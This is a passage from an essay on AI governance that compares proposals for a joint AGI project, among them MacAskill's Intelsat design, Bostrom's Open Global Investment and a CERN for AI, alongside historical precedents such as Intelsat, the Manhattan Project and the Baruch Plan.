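If rivals permanently take half of the developer's customers during the delay, the loss is 1 − 0.5/1.08, or about 54%. With these invented numbers, receiving the money later is enough to make the delay unwelcome, but most of the loss comes from competition. The result changes if the developer is short of cash, because a company that has to pay for data centres this year may fail during the delay even if its customers would have waited.

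### Whether a single project escapes the pressure

In this example, a merger would reduce the cost of a year's delay from 54% to 7%. A single project would also be less vulnerable to a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI, but only because its staff would have less leverage, whether or not they were right.

If private investors funded the project, they would still want a return on their money. At 8% a year, a project that had spent $500 billion would owe its investors another $40 billion for each year of delay. The project would also have revenue to protect, and its customers would have no competitor's product to switch to. If hospitals, banks and armies all depended on its model, switching the model off after a bad test would do enormous damage, and those customers would lobby against a shutdown.

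A state could fund the project instead and ask for no return, but it would have its own reasons to hurry. Legislators who vote on a budget every year want to see results, and elections would add more deadlines. Managers know that a project without results can lose all its funding. In 1993, for example, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. The head of an AI project who remembered this might hesitate to ask for a two-year pause.

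Politicians can fund a pause in a state project if they want one, because a government does not go bankrupt when one programme earns nothing. A state project therefore has more freedom to stop than a company with $800 billion of commitments, though whether it uses that freedom depends on who is in power.

### Remedies

#### Profit caps and the windfall clause

A profit cap can discourage gambling, but only if it is low enough. Suppose a careful plan would return 20 times the investment for certain, while a reckless one has an even chance of returning 300 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 150 times the investment on average, so investors who care only about money prefer it. A cap of 100 times lowers that average to 50, still more than the careful plan's 20. A cap of 30 times lowers it to 15, so the investors prefer the careful plan. OpenAI's first investors had a cap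 of 100 times, and few investors would accept one low enough to discourage gambling while competitors offered unlimited returns.

Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away a large part of any profit above a very high threshold. The clause applies to the company as a whole, and it makes teams safer in Armstrong's model of a race. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the idea in 2020 and proposed measuring the threshold as a share of world economic output.

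Companies can easily sign a windfall clause because it costs them nothing until their profits are enormous. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about $7 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the $1 trillion that Bostrom once gave as an example of a ceiling. Because the clause applies only to profits above the ceiling, it doesn't reduce the pressure to meet next year's revenue target, and companies still have a reason to race for the first trillion.

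For six years, OpenAI's non-profit held a claim on profits above the caps, which worked like a windfall clause. It gave up this claim, and what was reportedly about 2% of the shares, in return for 26% of the shares and the promise of more. The exchange leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI does moderately well, but worse off if it does spectacularly well. OpenAI has never published the caps, but if they had let investors and staff keep all profits up to $1 trillion, apart from the non-profit's 2%, the old arrangement would have been better for the non-profit once total profits passed about $1.3 trillion, leaving aside the promised extra shares.

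A company can renegotiate a promise of this kind before it has to pay, and has the most reason to do so when a windfall starts to look likely. Such a clause would be safer if the beneficiaries, or a public official acting for them, had to approve any change and had their own estimate of what they were giving up.

#### Mission-bound directors

Gioino's article is about a paper by Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter. They know of only three companies that have given directors the power to overrule investors for the sake of a mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode the board and gave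 the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

Fried sees the same result at OpenAI, where the directors who tried to make the company safer lost their seats and Altman stayed. He prefers Anthropic's structure because, as it stood in June, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust, and the trustees, knowing this, would avoid going too far.

Because the trustees must not go too far, the trust is more likely to survive but less useful in an emergency. They can win an argument about a month's delay, but would probably lose one about abandoning a model on which the company's value depends, which is the decision safety advocates most want them for. Three cases are too few to show that such directors generally fail, especially since Anthropic's directors have not yet faced a serious conflict.

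Directors have a better chance of protecting a project's mission from commercial pressure if someone outside the company can enforce their powers. Two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI ignores its safety committee. The committee would be stronger still if it had full-time staff and its members held no seats on the company's board and no shares that reward speed.

#### Public ownership

Governments could take a minority stake in AI companies or take them over. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration 5% of their shares. At Anthropic's first-day value, its 5% would have been worth about $88 billion. A 5% stake would give the public a share of the profits but no control. It would also give the government a financial reason to keep share prices high, even though it is supposed to regulate the companies. Norway has a similar conflict of interest,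 as its government owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and also sets climate policy. OpenAI has not said where its own 5% would come from. If it came from the foundation's shares, a charity would be paying on behalf of the other shareholders.

Nationalisation, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman and others called for in 2026, would remove private investors altogether, so a government could halt development without ruining anyone's business. Voters could also replace the people in charge, which they can't do at Anthropic or OpenAI.

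Nationalizing AI developers would be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic alone would have cost $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, about a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year. Politicians might then want the AI to earn that money back. Staff who lost their shares might leave for a company abroad.

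Nationalisation would not necessarily end the race, since the government could keep the developers separate, and even a merged project would still compete with China. It would also put frontier AI under the control of the administration that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its AI.

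## Designs for a joint project and their precedents

A government that took over the AI companies would still have to settle who makes the decisions, who can stop the project and what everyone outside it gets. So would an alliance or a group of investors. The table compares five proposals, some much more complete than others. One includes a draft treaty, while another leaves its voting rules open.

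| Design | Who owns it | Who decides | Exclusive? | Who can stop it | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Member states and other investors | Member states, by share of equity | Yes, for the largest training runs | The US by vote, and the founders with kill switches | Some profits and access, if they build no frontier AI |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders and directors | Optional | The host government | The chance to buy shares |
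| US-led allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | The US, after consulting the others | Eventually, through control of chips | The US, though allies can leave | Left open |
| CERN for AI | Countries and companies, in a legal form still to be chosen | Left open | Eventually, for the most capable AI | Left open | Access to models, often weaker ones, and discoveries |
| Centralised US project | The US government | Its leaders, with a board for safety | Yes, within the US | Technical staff, the board and the president | Left open |

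### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's design is the most detailed. He published it with a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) and named it after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

MacAskill proposes nine founding states. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan and China could both buy shares later.

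The equity would be split like this:

- The United States gets 52%.
- The other eight founders get 15%. They must share this between them, since the total would otherwise exceed 100%.
- Countries in good standing get 10%, half of it in equal parts and half according to population.
- Later investors, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies get profits but no votes.

The founders would pay in proportion to their shares, so the United States would contribute $520 billion to a trillion-dollar project. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he wants the project to be far enough ahead to stop when it needs to. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models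 with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the training would be supervised to ensure that the models could not do much AI research by themselves.

A country outside the project stays in good standing if it does not train such a model without permission or attack members. In return, it gets a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Outside countries that don't meet these conditions are shut out of all AI-related trade.

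#### One vote

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the principles the AI may follow, deploying a model, releasing its weights and changing the treaty itself. Starting a training run is not on the list, but training must follow a safety policy that members adopt by a two-thirds vote.

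Suppose the United States wants to release a new model's weights. Assume that countries have bought all of the last 23% of shares, the eight other founders split their 15% equally, and every share carries a vote. The United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote.

| Who votes for the release | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Under the draft treaty | If six founders must also agree |
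|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US alone | 52% | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| The Five Eyes | 59.5% | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| The US and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| The US, five other founders and buyers with 6% | 67.4% | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| The US and buyers with 15% | 67% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

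The last column is included because MacAskill's proposal is inconsistent about how major decisions pass. His summary requires the support of two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes, but his draft treaty requires only the votes. Under the summary's rule, the four chip-making founders could together block any major decision. Under the draft treaty, the United States could override all eight other founders if enough later buyers supported it.

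A second, more serious gap is that the treaty does not explain how to count shares that have no vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, or nobody had bought it yet, and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Under the draft treaty, it could then make every major decision alone and even rewrite the treaty. It would lose this power once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the 23. Under the stricter rule, it would still need five other founders.

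The board of governors would also be smaller than the list of founders suggests, since a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat. If the eight split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2% and the Netherlands slightly under 1%. Neither would get a seat, even though the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

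#### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill also proposes safeguards besides voting. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. The founders would also encrypt the model weights and divide them, so that nobody could use a model unless six of the nine founders agreed.

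*My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of the proposal, suggests Shamir's secret sharing. The secret (for example, the key to the encrypted weights) is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each founder receives one other point on the curve. If the curve is a degree-five polynomial, any six points determine it, but five points fit every possible secret equally well.

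This protects weights in storage better than weights in use. A computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controls the computer may be able to copy the model while it is running. Once six founders had unlocked a model for use in an American data centre, they would have to trust the Americans not to copy it or rely on the hardware to prevent copying.

The proposal also leaves open whether one founder could shut down all the data centres alone. If one could, any of nine governments could stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. If several had to agree, the United States might have time to seize the data centres first. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States would then keep its share whatever the others did.

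MacAskill calls the design tentative. Since first writing it, he has become more hesitant about any international project, because he now gives more weight to the chance that the intelligence explosion will be fairly mild and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What the original Intelsat did

Intelsat is some evidence that a dominant country will accept limits. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to host ground stations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States reached an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964, two years after Congress committed it to a global system.

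Members voted according to their estimated use of the network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from other members, close to the 14.7 points it would need under MacAskill's plan. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, such as those on budgets and launches. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

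COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system and bought the satellites from other firms. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. To get a quick agreement, the United States had promised to renegotiate later, and it did. From 1973 the new terms capped its votes at 40%, and COMSAT gradually lost its role as manager. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

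MacAskill's treaty contains a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964, however, everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States gave up later influence that it would probably have lost anyway. An AI project's lead could grow, in which case keeping the promise would mean giving up more. A satellite network was also useless without ground stations in other countries, while AGI might help its owner replace whatever its partners supply.

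In another way, the allies are better placed than they were in the 1960s. The United States then had nearly all the technology it needed, but today it depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. This gives the allies leverage before the project begins, though that leverage shrinks as the United States stockpiles chips or learns to make its own.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would have AGI built by one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there is only one, governments could subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips, and let it buy those competitors.

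The host government could still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom thinks that property rights are older and sturdier than any institution invented for AGI, and that powerful people will defend them if they own shares. A rival country that owns part of the company, perhaps up to 20%, also has less reason to race against it.

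Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

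This comparison is reasonable for who gets the money but poor for who has control. Bostrom's own example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of all shares in the top class and everyone else held shares in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. He would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but nothing in the model guarantees it. Anthropic's stock market listing shows how easily profits can be widely spread without votes being so, since anyone can now buy its shares but its founders can still outvote everyone else on most matters.

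The model's main advantage is that it needs few changes. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly resembles it, which matters if AGI is close and there is no time to negotiate a treaty. Because it changes so little, the model would also leave many present problems in place. If there were several companies, the race would continue, and if there were only one, the host government would face a powerful company that it had promised not to take over. Wide ownership would protect the company from seizure, but it would also create many influential opponents of a pause.

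### The US-led allied partnership

Belfield expects the United States to insist on the final say. In his partnership, allies and companies would help pay for the project and could raise objections, but would probably have no formal votes. Their main protection would be the option to leave and take their money, staff and chip-making equipment with them.

Belfield models his partnership on the program for the F-35 fighter jet, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies. Partner countries fall into three tiers based on how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and when. Belfield puts the F-35's initial development cost at $400 billion, comparable to that of the computing cluster his partnership would need. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

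The partnership would become exclusive gradually, without a ban on private projects. After a successful pilot, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and eventually only to the partnership. Companies could buy each generation of chips once the partnership had moved on to the next. Until then, they could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

Belfield uses his own judgement to rank this plan against a private project and a national one on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. The misuse ranking looks generous, because he would put the computing clusters in the United States, under American security agencies, and an ally that left could not take the current model with it. MacAskill's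 plan gives allies more power by putting half of the data centres abroad.

### The Manhattan Project and safeguards for a state project

Americans who want a government AI project often call it a new Manhattan Project. A congressional commission recommended one in 2024, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

The Manhattan Project put great power in few hands. General Leslie Groves ran it for the army. It had the highest priority for scarce materials, and officials hid its funding from most of Congress. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, and companies such as DuPont built and ran factories under contract. Harry Truman learned what the project was for only after Roosevelt died and he became president. The Interim Committee, which advised him on atomic energy and on using the bomb, was formed in 1945, when the work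 was nearly finished. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that four physicists advised this committee but were not members, and that their advice was not binding.

America's allies had little influence over the atomic bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. In 1946 Congress barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain then had to develop its own.

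A government starting a joint AI project today would be in a weaker position than the US government was in the Manhattan Project. The US government owned that project and hired companies to work on it, whereas AI companies now own most of the chips and employ most of the experts. A commentary in the South China Morning Post on the Genesis Mission, a 2025 plan to combine the resources of the US Department of Energy and technology companies, calls the American state a "mere tenant". AI companies also have many other customers, while the government was the only buyer of atomic bombs.

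Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, as a warning about relying on one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the heads of a few companies can decide almost alone to release a dangerous model. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government fires it, while a released model may do most of its damage later, when other people use it to make biological weapons or attack power grids. A project that copied Groves's control over the laboratory would therefore still need a way to control what happens after release.

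In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) objects more broadly that people tend to choose analogies to historical episodes that turned out tolerably, such as the nuclear arms race, and so imply that AI development will too.

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised American project safer if the government decides to have one. She does not argue for or against having it. Her seven features are:

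1. Information escalation. Staff report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders on a fixed schedule, after each large increase in computing power, and immediately in an emergency. Those who disagree with a decision have protected ways to object.
2. Pause protocols. The project sets limits in advance at which work must stop, and both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency halt.
3. Board oversight. Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or forbid training new models and giving them new permissions.
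4. Audit and risk monitoring. Auditors check the project's safety practices, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division. It follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises, including stolen weights, threats of war and an attempt to seize power inside the project.
6. A verification project. It develops ways to check that countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
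7. A plan for automated research. The board decides how far AI may speed up the work, and supervision increases as it does.

The rules for pausing are the most unusual part. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. At several points in a model's development, the builders would have to convince a supermajority of the board that continuing was safe. Engineers at NASA faced the opposite burden of proof, having to show that continuing was unsafe.

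A saboteur could misuse the right to halt a run, though only for a short time. The more serious weakness is how the board might be appointed. One model is an existing nuclear safety board, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. A president whose party controlled the Senate could choose a compliant board, even with a limit on how many members came from one party. Hastings-Woodhouse also confines the board to technical safety, and her report does not address the wider danger of concentrated power. The safeguards she proposes would make an accident less likely, but would do little to stop a president who wanted to use a safe and obedient AI to stay in office.

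### CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them, and they hoped to rebuild European science after the war. Each member state has one vote, and the council takes most decisions by simple majority, according to Chatham House. No country has a voting share close to the 52% that MacAskill would give the United States. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results.

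CERN's rules suit particle physics because a rival gains little by reading the results first, but frontier AI has military and commercial uses, and its model weights are worth stealing. CERN also had no private competitors to absorb. Even so, politics affected CERN in 2022, when its council suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine.

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different things, from a European computing centre to a merger of all frontier developers. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a version close to a merger. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would have a growing group of countries and companies take four steps:

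1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Work together on safety, and agree on a plan for developing AI far beyond human level.
3. Pool computing power, staff and secret methods to carry out the plan.
4. Distribute the results around the world, often as weaker versions of the best model.

Brundage's steps would overlap, but he thinks the order matters because if the companies pooled their methods before they had good security, a thief could steal everyone's secrets at once. The first step, improving security, would also help MacAskill's plan. Founders who had divided a model's weights would need chips with protected areas that make a model harder to steal while it is running, so that they could trust each other's data centres. Chips had such areas when Brundage wrote, around the end of 2024, but a full-sized frontier model did not fit in them.

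In the second step, companies would test each other's models before release, and outside scientists could study the best models without receiving the weights. This would expose a project to more criticism than any of the other designs. But Brundage also wants to limit how many people know all the project's methods, and he admits that too much compartmentalisation might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

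Brundage wants to centralise the technology but not the decisions about it. He suggests asking governments and the public what risks are acceptable, requiring more people to approve more important decisions, and choosing some decision-makers by lot. He leaves open how votes would be divided and how companies would make money from the results, and he is unsure what to do about military uses. Members would be most likely to quarrel over these three questions.

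Chatham House considers a smaller joint project that would only study safety. It could produce tests and tools that companies have little reason to pay for. But it would depend on the companies for access to the best models, would learn of new dangers late, and might struggle to hire people who want to work at the frontier.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous technology under international ownership. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

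The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan, never adopted it. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

Each side had asked the other to take the first big risk. Brundage tries to avoid this by having members commit in small steps. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would do the same, and the first would then raise its contribution to 3%. Members could also sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. This would work better among American companies than between the United States and China, because a government can't easily tell whether its rival has really contributed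 1% of its computing power.

Brundage sees two other reasons why AI might turn out differently. Atomic weapons began as a secret military programme, while AI began in companies with customers and shareholders in many countries. AI also depends on a few suppliers, such as ASML, that a coalition could control. But Baruch made his offer when only one country had the bomb, whereas several American and several Chinese companies are already close to the frontier of AI.

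### Inspectors before a laboratory

Some critics think governments should set up an inspection agency before they try to build a joint laboratory. They argue that the joint project governments would most readily fund is a new public laboratory, which would start far behind the companies and do little for safety. They think merging all the companies and pausing development would help much more but is unrealistic. In their view, the world lacks enforcement more than research, so governments should first agree on a few things that no developer may do, then create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check compliance.

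AI may be easier to inspect than nuclear technology. Frontier models need huge data centres full of specialised chips, and Belfield notes that many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between six and 59 manufacturers. He would let countries import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Inspectors might also send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a slow response may mean that a chip is being used for a secret training run.

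The best reply comes from the American report on which Baruch based his plan. A group of advisers that included Oppenheimer concluded in March 1946 that inspection alone would fail. They reasoned that inspectors who only watched would soon know less than the people doing the work, so the international authority had to do the dangerous work itself. Inspection later failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear sites. AI inspectors could fall behind even faster, and METR's work at Anthropic has already shown how much they depend on what a company lets them see and publish.

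Inspectors also can't enforce a limit that nobody has agreed on. If the United States and China set no limit on the speed of AI development, an agency could report that both were racing but couldn't make either slow down.

The case for starting with inspection is stronger than the case for starting with a joint laboratory. An exclusive project needs inspectors anyway, because its members have to know that nobody is secretly training a rival model. Under MacAskill's treaty, nobody could determine which countries were in good standing without them. If the merger never happened, inspection would still make it easier to trust that separate developers were keeping to a common limit. A joint laboratory set up before inspection began might spend years catching up with the companies and still not know what its rivals were doing.

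Belfield proposes both an agency and a partnership, and would let the agency supervise the partnership, so the choice between them is partly a matter of emphasis. An AI agency would probably come too late if it acquired real powers as slowly as the IAEA, which was founded in 1957. The treaty that obliged most countries to accept IAEA inspections took effect only in 1970, 13 years later.

### Which problems the designs address

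Of the five plans, MacAskill's does the most to limit concentrated power, because only it would give other governments both votes on the largest decisions and a physical way to stop the machines. These protections depend on the stricter voting rule and a clear rule on non-voting shares. Like any alliance of governments, the plan would do less to protect the members' own citizens.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the best safeguards against bias, which are to set limits in advance and have a separate team estimate the risk. Brundage's open testing is more promising against institutional pride, because it brings in critics who did not build the system and whose reputations do not depend on it. Both sets of safeguards would fit into MacAskill's or Belfield's project, neither of which has safeguards as good.

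An American state project would face the least commercial pressure. Investors in MacAskill's project would expect a return, but the voting shareholders would be governments, which can tolerate losses for longer than most companies. Belfield wants companies to profit from the partnership so that they cooperate willingly, but those profits give them a reason to oppose delays. Bostrom's model does the least to limit this pressure, since it relies on investors to pay for AGI and on their self-interest to protect the company.

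None of the designs can make the strongest member, the United States, keep its promises once the project has succeeded. Until then, it needs its partners' chips, money and experts, so it has a reason to respect their votes. An AI that could design chips, run factories and defend the country that controls it would remove much of that need. The other founders could use their kill switches before this happened, but they would have to act while the United States was still keeping the agreement, without knowing whether it would continue to. If they waited for proof that it would break the agreement, the United States might already have a copy of the weights and enough chips of its own to run the AI.
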